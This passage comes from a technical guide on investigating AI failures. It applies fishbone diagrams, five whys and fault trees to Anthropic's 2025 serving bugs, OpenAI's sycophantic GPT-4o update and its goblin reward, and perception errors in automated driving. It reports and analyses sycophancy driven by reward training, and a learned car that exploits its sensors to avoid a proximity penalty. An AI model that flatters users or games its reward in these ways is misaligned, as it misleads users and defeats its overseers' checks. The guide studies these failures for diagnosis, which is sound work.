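Pittaras and McGregor give no agreement figure. Humbatova and colleagues give counts instead of kappa. In their study, 111 of the 1,059 documents, about 10%, went to a meeting of all the authors. In their interview data, two evaluators gave conflicting labels to only 6 of 297 passages, but in 196 cases only one of them had labelled the passage. People seem to disagree more about whether there is a problem than about what to call it, so it is sensible for participants to list causes separately before the group draws the diagram.

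### Three faults behind worse answers from Claude

In August 2025, users of Claude, a family of language models from the company Anthropic, began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three faults in the software and hardware that served the model, although the model itself would have been a natural suspect. The postmortem contains no fishbone diagram, but its findings fit on one. A team could reasonably have listed the candidates below in late August.

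| Category | Candidate cause | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Data, objective, training run | Someone had replaced or retrained the model | Infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems |
| Evaluation | Tests missed a fall in quality | Yes, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes |
| Prompts and context | New instructions made answers worse | Not among the causes |
| Serving software and hardware | Some servers ran the model incorrectly | Yes, in three separate ways |
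| Conditions of use | Complaints had risen by chance | Early reports were hard to tell from normal variation |
| Human oversight | Engineers could not see the bad answers | Partly, because privacy controls limited their access |
| Organisation | The company had reduced quality to cope with demand | Anthropic denies ever doing so |

On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

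On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), engineers deployed new code for choosing the next token. This code exposed a fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, and the fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

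Comparing platforms helps separate serving faults from learned ones. If the same weights give good answers on one platform and bad ones on another, the weights cannot be the cause of the difference. Anthropic's models, for example, also run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, which the TPU misconfiguration and the compiler fault did not affect.

Replaying a request is less reliable. The compiler fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. One good replay does not rule out a serving fault. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there anyway. Engineers were also still finding affected models late in the investigation, and linked the older Opus 3 to one of the faults only on 12 September, according to Anthropic's public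 status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Similar complaints in spring 2026 had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again lists three changes, but these were in the products around the model, mainly the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be less wordy. Most of these causes belong under prompts and context, whereas an investigator who reused the 2025 diagram would have started with the chips. Anthropic explains that because each change affected different traffic at a different time, the combined effect looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff had been using different builds from the public and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop caused by a prompt change.

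### What the diagram leaves out

A fishbone diagram has no equivalent of a gate. In December 2024, Anthropic had installed a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide the compiler fault. Engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Tokens went missing only when the compiler fault, the removal of the workaround, and particular batch sizes and model configurations combined. A fault tree would put these under an AND gate, whereas a fishbone shows them as three separate lines. It also shows weak tests and the routing error as the same sort of cause, although the tests only let the problem last longer and didn't make any answer worse. Koessler and Schuett also point out that the diagram cannot show feedback loops.

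The diagram also doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The 29 August change helped raise the share of misrouted requests twentyfold, but it would get one line like every other cause. Teams often finish by voting on the most likely causes, which only measures opinion. It is more useful to write beside each cause an observation that would rule it out and the name of someone who can make it. For example, an engineer can test "someone replaced the model" by checking whether the files on the servers have changed.

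The layout also encourages people to find a cause for every category. An empty bone looks like unfinished work, so participants tend to fill it with something plausible. In the 2025 case, all three initial faults belonged on a single bone, and the bones for data, objective and training run should have ended up empty.

### Letting a language model write the first draft

Language models can list candidate causes for a fishbone diagram in seconds. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) used them to collect potential causes across many cases by inferring them from incident reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a later tool that sorted the whole AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. Public reports often lack the decisive technical facts, which is a problem for models and human annotators alike.

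Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, had a customised GPT-4 build fault trees from short descriptions of four systems, including aircraft brakes and a tank with overfill protection. They ran each system 15 to 20 times. An analyst typically needed 5 to 10 attempts to correct a tree, and some errors remained. One system needed two working air-conditioning packs to maintain the cabin air, so the failure of either was enough to cause trouble. GPT-4 consistently joined the two failures with AND instead of OR, possibly because the description contained the word "both".

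That mistake makes the tree show a backup that does not exist. If each pack fails independently with probability 0.01, the correct OR gate gives about 0.02, while the AND gate gives 0.0001, which is 200 times too low. The York researchers still found the "fast, flawed" drafts useful, and Clegg (2024), in *why was FLAGPT making errors and should we blame the underlying mode?*, estimates that the same work takes three to seven times as long by hand. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these error counts are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also warned that someone who does not already know the system would struggle to judge the draft, and that warning remains more relevant than the counts.

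*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Models wrote root-cause reports on two real test failures, and six practitioners assessed the reports. Those written by cooperating agents were not consistently better than those written by a single agent, which was faster and cheaper. With only two failures and six assessors, the trial is weak evidence about quality.

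A complete-looking draft may also narrow what people look for. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this effect. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the safety problems in a system and an AI would find 65%. If the AI goes first, the engineer can add only problems from the remaining 35%, and finds fewer of them than usual. Siddique multiplies the engineer's ability by 0.8 for thinking within the draft's categories, by 0.3 because most of the effort goes into checking the draft, by 0.7 for findings dropped because the AI did not have them, and by 0.6 for a shorter deadline. Together they find

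$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.85 \times (0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6) \approx 0.68,$$

which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer goes first and the AI then looks for gaps, the model gives about 90%.

Siddique chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The comparison is also uneven, because the 90% assumes the engineer has the full time. If the same 0.6 applies to the engineer's first pass, the result falls to about 67%, no better than starting from the AI's draft. With the full time in both cases, starting without the AI gives 90% and starting from its draft gives 70%. So in this model, starting without the AI is better only if managers do not use the AI as a reason to shorten the schedule.

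Having people list causes before asking a model for additions is still a sensible default for a fishbone session, since the extra step takes very little effort. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (Shentu and Trapp, 2026) describes a tool that suggests new sub-causes for an existing fault tree while the analyst leads the work, using a lane-keeping system as the example. A fishbone team can do the same with its finished diagram and mark the model's additions in another colour, so that later readers can see which causes people thought of themselves.

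## Asking why after the answer "the model learned it"

A fishbone diagram sets out many candidate causes side by side. The five whys method traces one of them backwards. It is quick and needs no special training, but with a learned component, investigators tend to get stuck after two or three answers.

### One chain and its critics

The standard example of five whys is Ohno's stopped machine, which he traced from a blown fuse to a missing strainer. Lean Blog's *Even Ohno's Classic "5 Whys" Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), by the consultant Mark Graban, counts seven steps in it, because Ohno put two answers in the first line and two in the last. A bigger problem is that the chain ends without asking why the strainer was missing. Graban continues the chain in a variant where a robot is missing its filter. A worker had taken the filter to repair another robot because the stockroom had run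 out, and it had run out because the reorder level was too low. Raising that level helps all the robots, not just the one missing its filter.

Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, objects that the method allows only one causal chain. In Card's example, a patient receives another patient's medicine. One team finds that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, that it was missing because the printer had jammed, and that the printer had jammed because it was badly designed. Another team starts from two patients with similar names in one room, moves to a norovirus outbreak that left the ward short of nurses, and ends at a culture of "just get the job done". Both chains are reasonable, but a full tree of the same incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. Card also sees no reason to prefer the last link when choosing what to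 fix. Making it impossible to give medicine without checking the wristband would do more than buying a better printer.

A chain can also be wrong at almost every link. In a popular teaching example, the Washington Monument is crumbling because of harsh cleaning chemicals, which staff need because of pigeons, which come for the spiders, which come for the midges, which come for the lights. According to Card, a later check found that the building was the Lincoln Memorial, the damage came from water, and pigeons had nothing to do with it. Turning the lights on an hour later did cut the midges by about 85%, but tourists who wanted photographs complained and the old lighting hours came back.

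Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)*, an essay by the software engineer John Allspaw, argues that asking "why" too easily leads to asking "who". In its example, a server failed because an engineer misused a subsystem, and the engineer misused it for lack of training. Allspaw would rather ask how the engineer went about the work and what made the code seem safe to release. The essay also argues that investigators construct causes instead of finding them, since they choose where to stop. It quotes Leveson's list of common reasons for stopping: the answer is familiar, something can be done about it, there is no more information, or the next answer would embarrass the organisation.

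Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys*, from a company that sells incident-management software, replies that nobody has to stop at five, that the chain may branch into a tree, and that a group can supply what one person doesn't know. Graban (2009), in *The 5 Whys Only Work When They’re Sequential, Not Scattershot*, also allows for branches. Branching answers the complaint about a single chain, and the method still takes little more than a meeting. Involving a group does not fully answer the complaint about knowledge, because everyone in it may accept the same wrong explanation, as with the pigeons. Card counted the English health service among the method's promoters, but NHS England's later *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) calls the result "very superficial" and advises against using it as a key technique for safety incidents in complex systems. A branched chain is still a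 reasonable way to start on a learned component, provided somebody tests the links afterwards.

### Why the chain stalls

Suppose a car's detector misses a cyclist carrying a ladder. Why? It gave the image a low score. Why? The model had learned to score such images that way, or the training data had no cyclists with ladders.

"The model learned it" is nearly always true, because training determined all the weights. The same answer explains every cyclist the detector found as well as any it missed. It does rule out a fault in the serving software, like those that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, but it leaves open every cause in the data, the objective and the training run.

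"The training data lacked it" has a similar weakness, though it sounds more specific. The data lacks almost every exact scene a car will encounter, and the detector handles most of them correctly. The answer becomes informative only with a comparison. For example, the detector might miss 30% of cyclists with large loads and 2% of other cyclists, and large loads might be very rare in the training images. Even then, nobody knows whether more such images would help until somebody adds them and retrains the detector.

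Neither answer identifies anyone who could have acted differently. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's suggestion that accident reports blame operators so often because it is hard to trace a chain of causes "through" a human. Tracing one through a neural network is just as hard. Investigators can instead ask about the people who trained, tested and deployed the model.

**What in the data or objective rewarded the behaviour?** OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that got past "the model learned it". Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per reply elsewhere. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write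 the kinds of answers that reward signals score highly. The investigators compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for answers that used these words.

That did not explain the goblins in ordinary replies. The investigators tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. They also found many goblins in the examples used to train the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so its coding tool needed a written instruction to keep goblins out.

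The same question has a mathematical form for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people who need correcting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agree with the user before reward training, $\bar r_A$ and $\bar r_C$ the average rewards for agreeing and correcting answers, and $\beta$ the strength with which training pushes towards reward. When $\beta$ is small, the share of agreeing answers changes by about

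$$\beta\,p(1-p)(\bar r_A-\bar r_C).$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward gap of 0.5, agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. If the model almost never agrees to begin with, the reward has little to amplify. An investigator can measure the reward gap without training anything. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

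**Why did testing not reveal the behaviour?** Perhaps no test covered it, the test was too small, or the test did reveal it and somebody launched anyway. Each cause calls for a different change.

**Why did the system rely on the output?** A missed cyclist is dangerous if the brakes depend on that detector alone. Somebody chose that design, and could have chosen a different one regardless of what the network had learned.

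### The sycophancy episode as a branched chain

OpenAI began rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 three days after its release. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave essentially one cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives the other causes.

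In the table below, "observed" means somebody reported the fact directly, and "tested" means somebody changed the suspected cause and looked for a change in the effect. A "conjectured" link is plausible but has been neither observed nor tested.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Why did flattery increase? | The update changed the model | Tested roughly, by going back to the earlier version |
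| What rewarded it? | The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Observed |
| | That reward favoured agreeable replies | Conjectured ("likely") |
| | The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | Conjectured ("we believe") |
| | ChatGPT's memory of the user made it worse | Observed in some cases, conjectured as a general cause |
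| Why did testing not reveal it? | No evaluation before launch tracked sycophancy | Observed |
| | Such an evaluation would have stopped the launch | Conjectured |
| Why did the update go out? | OpenAI trusted the trial users who liked it over the expert testers who felt it was slightly off | Observed |
| Why did so much depend on the replies? | People were asking for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for OpenAI | Observed |

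The links about the organisation are much better supported than those about training. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that teams "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on conversations that users had liked. This is more definite than OpenAI's own wording, but the article describes no experiment, so the link remains a conjecture.

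Other research makes this plausible but doesn't settle it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. So people do not reward flattery in every setting, and only OpenAI's own thumbs data could show whether ChatGPT's users did.

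The newspaper's account also differs from OpenAI's on the testers. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, testing did reveal the problem, and the missing evaluation matters less than the decision to go ahead, which is in both accounts.

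Someone who stopped at the first account would change only how OpenAI weights feedback. The second account also led OpenAI to add sycophancy evaluations and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

### Testing a link

When the model can be rerun, an investigator can often test a conjecture. The easiest test is to replay the input that produced the bad output. This requires the model version, its settings and everything the model received, including hidden instructions and stored memories. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies deploying a model may not be able to monitor all the context users supply. Replaying the input shows how often the behaviour occurs under those conditions, but not why it occurs.

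To find out why, the investigator can change one condition and hold the rest constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested memory this way on 14 models, using 3,298 messages written for invented users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can contribute to inappropriate agreement, but it cannot show how much memory contributed in April 2025.

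xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, used the same approach after Grok posted offensive replies in July 2025. A statement reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) describes "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that engineers removed parts of the instructions to see what changed, and it names three lines as responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the next link, a code update that had brought back outdated instructions.

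Removing one line of the prompt at a time can mislead. If either of two lines is enough to cause the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing, and the investigator wrongly rules out both. Formal definitions of actual cause exist partly to handle such cases. The investigator can also remove lines in combination, and testing every combination of three lines takes only eight versions of the prompt.

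Sampled outputs make all these comparisons expensive in replays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of $p_1$ to a rate of $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent replies under each condition. A rise from 20% to 27% takes about 570, and a rise from 37% to 40% about 4,100. Ten replays before and ten after would tell the investigator very little about effects of this size. The replays should also cover many prompts if the claim is about the model's behaviour in general, because 4,000 replays of one prompt only measure that prompt.

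Swapping the model version shows whether something in an update caused a change. This is easy if the company has kept the old version, but it cannot separate the thumbs data from the other changes in the update. It also explains only the difference between the two versions, so it misses any cause of failure they share. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI went back to was itself sycophantic, and chief executive Sam Altman complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates.

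Retraining without the suspected data or reward is the most direct test of a link in the training branch, and the most expensive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did it on a small scale with the open model Llama 3.2 3B. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, they trained the model once with an automated judge that rewarded the value and once with a judge that rewarded its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% when the value was rewarded and 36.93% when its opposite was. It was higher with the value rewarded in all 20 pairs, which would happen about once in a million times if each pair were equally likely to go either way.

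The judge's instructions therefore affected this model, but by only three points, and most of the agreement occurred either way. The researchers had picked values likely to produce the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. An experiment on a small model shows that a mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that the mechanism caused a particular failure in GPT-4o.

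OpenAI could have run a closer test by repeating the last stage of training without the thumbs data. To test its idea that several changes combined, it would have needed more runs. It named three of the changes (user feedback, memory and fresher data), and testing every combination of them would take eight models. Measuring the reward gap first, as Shapira and colleagues did, would show whether the thumbs data justified the extra training runs.

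### Where to stop

Someone can always ask why again. Lean Blog repeats an example from Tracey Richardson, a former Toyota group leader, in which "Why was I late for work?" eventually leads to "the Earth rotates". A workable rule is to stop at a decision that somebody could have made differently and whose effect can be checked. Jeff Liker, who writes about Toyota, similarly recommends stopping at a "controllable cause that will make an impact", but the rule here adds that the effect must be checkable.

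"The model learned to flatter" fails the rule because it is not a decision. "OpenAI gave the thumbs data this much weight" passes because engineers can lower the weight, retrain and measure the result. "No evaluation tracked sycophancy" also passes, because they can run a new evaluation on the stored April version and see whether it detects the sycophancy. "OpenAI competes for users" is true but fails, because nobody at the company could have decided otherwise.

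A harder case falls in between. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025, and that the version OpenAI released did well on it. Somebody chose that measure, and OpenAI could check its effect by working out which candidate version would have won without it. The chain of whys should therefore reach at least that choice, even though it is a less comfortable answer than a missing test. Each branch may contain several decisions whose effects can be checked, and the earliest isn't necessarily the best one to change.

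The rule does not remove the arbitrariness that Leveson describes, because a company's own investigators may still stop tracing decisions just below senior management. They can at least make that choice visible by writing down the next question and why they did not pursue it. Allspaw warns that naming a decision can turn into blaming whoever made it, so the record should also include what those people knew. In April 2025, they knew that evaluation results were good, that trial users liked the new version, and that a team of testers thought something was off.

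## Building a fault tree with a neural network in it

The gates in a fault tree record whether two causes had to occur together or whether either was enough. A chain of whys, even a branched one, does not record this. The hard part with a learned component is deciding what to draw below the event "the network's output was wrong".

### Three ways to draw the network

The simplest choice is to draw the network's failure as an undeveloped event, the diamond that fault-tree notation uses for an event the analyst has decided not to break down. Pai does something similar in the tree for the aircraft system, where a malfunction of the whole learned component is a single basic event. The system processes several images before it confirms a sign, so an analyst could also draw this event as a k-out-of-n gate over the responses to single images. A single event is enough for someone studying the system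 around the network, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain the wrong output.

Another choice is to split the event by kind of error. A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, put it in the wrong class or find it too late. These errors lead to different accidents. A car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle may run into it, while a car that brakes hard for a false detection may be hit from behind. Investigators can often tell from the logs which error occurred without knowing how the network works inside. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, worked from more than ten hours of public road-test video. They sorted errors by output partly because finding root causes would have required hardware and software details that outsiders don't have.

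The kinds of error need careful definitions because they can overlap. A late detection is a run of missed detections followed by a correct one, so an analyst who puts "missed" and "late" under the same OR gate may count one error twice.

The last option is to split the event into a performance insufficiency and a triggering condition, joined by an AND gate. This split comes from ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality.

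### Failing with nothing broken

The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this standard implicitly assumes a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the dangers that remain when everything works as designed. In its terminology, the source of such a danger is a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification, such as a rule that lets the car follow too closely, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor with too short a range.

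In ISO 21448's model of cause and effect, a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in a component, which then gives a wrong output. The vehicle then behaves dangerously, for example by not braking. Harm follows if the situation allows it, say because there is a car ahead, and nobody reacts in time. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. On a straight road this makes no difference. When there is a slower car ahead in a bend, the radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the cars collide.

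*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) applies the model to neural networks and adds a first link, a general weakness of networks that causes the insufficiency. In its example, the weakness is brittleness, the triggering condition is an image altered to fool the network, and the output is a wrong prediction. The model suits networks because a network that misses a pedestrian has usually computed exactly what its weights specify, so an investigator who looked only for malfunctions would find none.

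Such failures seem to be common. Fu and colleagues examined more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when automated driving stops and a human driver takes over) that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The ratio is rough because companies described the causes in varying detail, and it covers disengagements, not accidents.

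A tree needs room for both types of cause, since the computer that runs the network can also break down. Let $W$ be a wrong output, $F$ a fault in the hardware or software that runs the network, $I$ the insufficiency and $C$ the triggering condition. Then

$$W = F + IC.$$

The three serving faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 would go under $F$, as would a neuron that randomly changes its connections during operation. Salay and colleagues explain that the neuron problem is an ordinary fault in the software running the network, though it looks specific to neural networks.

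### When the AND gate is circular

An AND gate is informative if analysts can establish each of its inputs separately. They can do this for the radar by measuring its field of view in a workshop and looking up the bend on a map. With a network, the accident is often the only evidence of the insufficiency. Unless someone has tested the detector on other cyclists carrying ladders, the inputs "the detector cannot recognise cyclists carrying ladders" and "a cyclist carrying a ladder appeared" both describe the same missed cyclist.

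The standard's definitions make this easy. Koopman and Widen quote its definition of a performance insufficiency as a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour "when activated by one or more triggering conditions". Conrad and Schildbach simplify its definition of a triggering condition to a condition that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) similarly describes an insufficiency as something that certain conditions can reveal.

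Let $M$ be the set of images that the network gets wrong. If $I$ means only that $M$ is not empty, it is true of practically every network. If $C$ means only that the camera took an image in $M$, then $C$ implies $I$, so $IC = C$, and $C$ just restates that the network got the image wrong.

The split is useful when an investigator uses the insufficiency to predict something about other cases and checks the prediction. For example, the investigator might find that the detector misses 30% of cyclists with large loads and 2% of other cyclists. The investigator can also change one side at a time, first running the same network on the image with the ladder removed, then running an improved network on the original image. If each change on its own restores the detection, the AND gate is justified for that image.

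Someone still has to think of a triggering condition, such as a ladder, before it can go into the fault tree. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) write in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that ISO 21448 lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. Their method uses a Bayesian network and statistical tests to pick out scenes. Experts suggest conditions that might be responsible, and the researchers add these to the model and test again. The retest is the most important step here because a suggested condition can fail it.

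Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that finding triggering conditions "may neither be feasible nor necessary" for assuring safety. A detector may miss an object because of the background or a pattern of noise that nobody can describe, and it may be impossible to make a second image that differs only in the suspected condition. They add that engineers can measure how often the detector fails in each type of situation without knowing why. This is a good argument before an accident, but afterwards someone has to explain a particular failure, and a failure rate for foggy roads doesn't explain why the detector failed in that case.

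### Working backwards from lost braking

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's own method focuses on how errors spread through the rest of the car, not on what triggers them. The events in its tree are patterns of errors over time. If a detector misses another vehicle in one frame, the error is usually harmless because the car can brake a little harder a moment later.

Their example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It plans to brake gently at 1 m/s² and stop 5 metres short, which takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten frames per second.

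They start with the top event. "The car stops braking" is too vague, so they ask how long an interruption has to be before a collision is possible. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s² afterwards, but they assume that during the interruption it speeds up by 1 m/s². The answer depends on when the interruption occurs, and a short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose that the car has slowed to speed $v$ when braking stops, and that braking resumes after $\tau$ seconds. At the start of the interruption the vehicle ahead is $v^2/2 + 5$ metres away. The car travels $v\tau + \tau^2/2$ metres before it brakes again, and then needs $(v+\tau)^2/16$ metres to stop. The two vehicles just touch if

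$$\frac{v^2}{2} + 5 = v\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v+\tau)^2}{16}.$$

The smallest $\tau$ that satisfies this is $\sqrt{35/9}$, or about 1.97 seconds, which is Czarnecki and Kuwajima's figure. It occurs when the car has nearly stopped, at about 2.5 metres per second. One long interruption is worse than several short ones. In their example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, while a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed. The top event therefore becomes "braking was interrupted in at least 19 of the 150 time steps". Losing braking in fewer steps cannot cause a collision.

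The next step back is the driving policy, conventional software that sets how hard the car brakes. It stops braking when its input shows no vehicle ahead. That input comes from the tracker, which combines detections from successive frames into a continuous record of each object. The car goes one time step without braking for each time step in which the tracker loses the vehicle, so the event at this level is "the tracker lost the vehicle in at least 19 time steps".

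The tracker gets its input from the detector. It drops an object only after several consecutive frames without a detection, so it hides short gaps. Nineteen single misses, each followed by a detection, would do no harm. The exact list of dangerous patterns is complicated, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace it with a simpler condition that every dangerous pattern meets. In their model the tracker can hide misses but never add any, so 19 lost time steps require at least 19 missed detections. The event at this level is "the detector missed the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 frames". The tree uses a separate kind of arrow to show that this event is necessary but not sufficient for a collision.

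They checked the approach with real driving software in a detailed simulator. The car in this test stops within 56 frames, so the numbers differ from those above. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe, with the tracker bridging 9 of them. They then hid the stationary vehicle from the tracker for a set number of frames at the worst moment, and ran each case 100 times.

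| Consecutive missed frames | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 23 | 0% |
| 24 | 17% |
| 27 | 100% |

The model was therefore cautious by about seven frames, mainly because the simulated car did not speed up as much as the model assumed. (No collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

The fault tree's result depends on how the conventional parts are modelled. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus and ran into its rear half. The detector had found the rear half, but the tracking system ignored it in favour of the front half. The tracker added misses of its own, so a collision was possible even if the detector made few errors.

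The basic example also assumes that the car knows its own speed. A larger version of the tree adds a speed estimate that is too low, which makes the car brake too gently. Such errors can be harmless. Even if the car brakes at only half the level the policy commands, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, because the policy commands harder braking as the gap shrinks. But the effects of a low speed estimate and missed frames can add up, so analysts have to recalculate the safe number of missed frames for the largest speed error they regard as normal.

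### Where the logic stops

The method cannot take the next step back, from the detector to the camera image. Engineers can read the policy and the tracker and work out which inputs lead to a given output, but no one can read a large network and describe all the images that would make it miss a vehicle in 19 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead propose testing on recorded drives, grouped by conditions such as weather, road layout and type of vehicle, and measuring how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each group. This can put a probability on the node, but it does not explain why the detector misses the vehicle.

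The analysis needs at least some conventional parts, or interfaces whose contents people can interpret. It does not work for systems made up mainly of neural networks, because their parts exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 not encourage "end-to-end" networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands.

Salay and colleagues found "nothing different about the failure analysis" of learned and programmed components, and thought the existing method fitted even strange failures. In one of their examples, a car is penalized for driving too close to other cars, and learns to avoid the penalty by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors so that they don't detect how close it is. An analyst can trace this to a fault in the reward.

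In later work, ISO 21448 extends the analysis to failures not caused by a fault, and the error patterns show that "wrong output" is too coarse an event, because one missed frame is harmless but 27 in a row are not. Czarnecki is an author of both the 2017 and the 2023 paper, and the later paper is better read as refining the earlier one than as retracting it.

### Removing branches after a crash

Suppose that a car with driver assistance has hit a stationary vehicle. Let $K$ be "the brakes did not respond", $S$ "the speed estimate was too low" and $N$ "the driver did not brake in time". With $F$, $I$ and $C$ as before, a simple tree is

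$$T = K + (S + F + IC)\,N.$$

The investigator looks for evidence that sets an event to false, which removes every cut set containing it.

| Event | Evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|
| $K$: brakes did not respond | Brake pressure followed every command |
| $S$: speed estimate too low | The logged speed matches the speed calculated from video |
| $F$: fault in the computer running the network | The same weights on another computer miss the vehicle in the same recorded frames |
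| $F$ and $IC$ together | The log shows too few missed frames to cause a collision |
| $N$: driver did not brake in time | The pedal sensor shows early, firm braking |

Counting missed frames is a sensible first step because a low count rules out the whole network branch without any study of the network. In the 150-frame scenario, 12 misses would be low enough, provided the speed estimate was right and the tracker behaved as its model assumes. If the log shows 60 misses and the evidence rules out $K$, $S$ and $F$, the tree reduces to $T = ICN$. The replay uses recorded frames, so it cannot rule out a camera fault, which needs its own event in a full tree.

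Sometimes the evidence is consistent with more than one cut set. In the pump example from the beginning, where $T = P + AB$, suppose the power supply was dead and both pumps were broken. Under the usual test, an event is a cause if the water would have kept running without it. By this test, none of the three events caused the failure, because the water would still have stopped if any one of them had not happened.

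Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause handles such cases by letting the investigator first imagine changes to other events. If the power had been on, the water would have depended on the main pump, so the main pump's failure can count as a cause. The definition limits which changes are allowed, and its three versions (original, updated and modified) set different limits.

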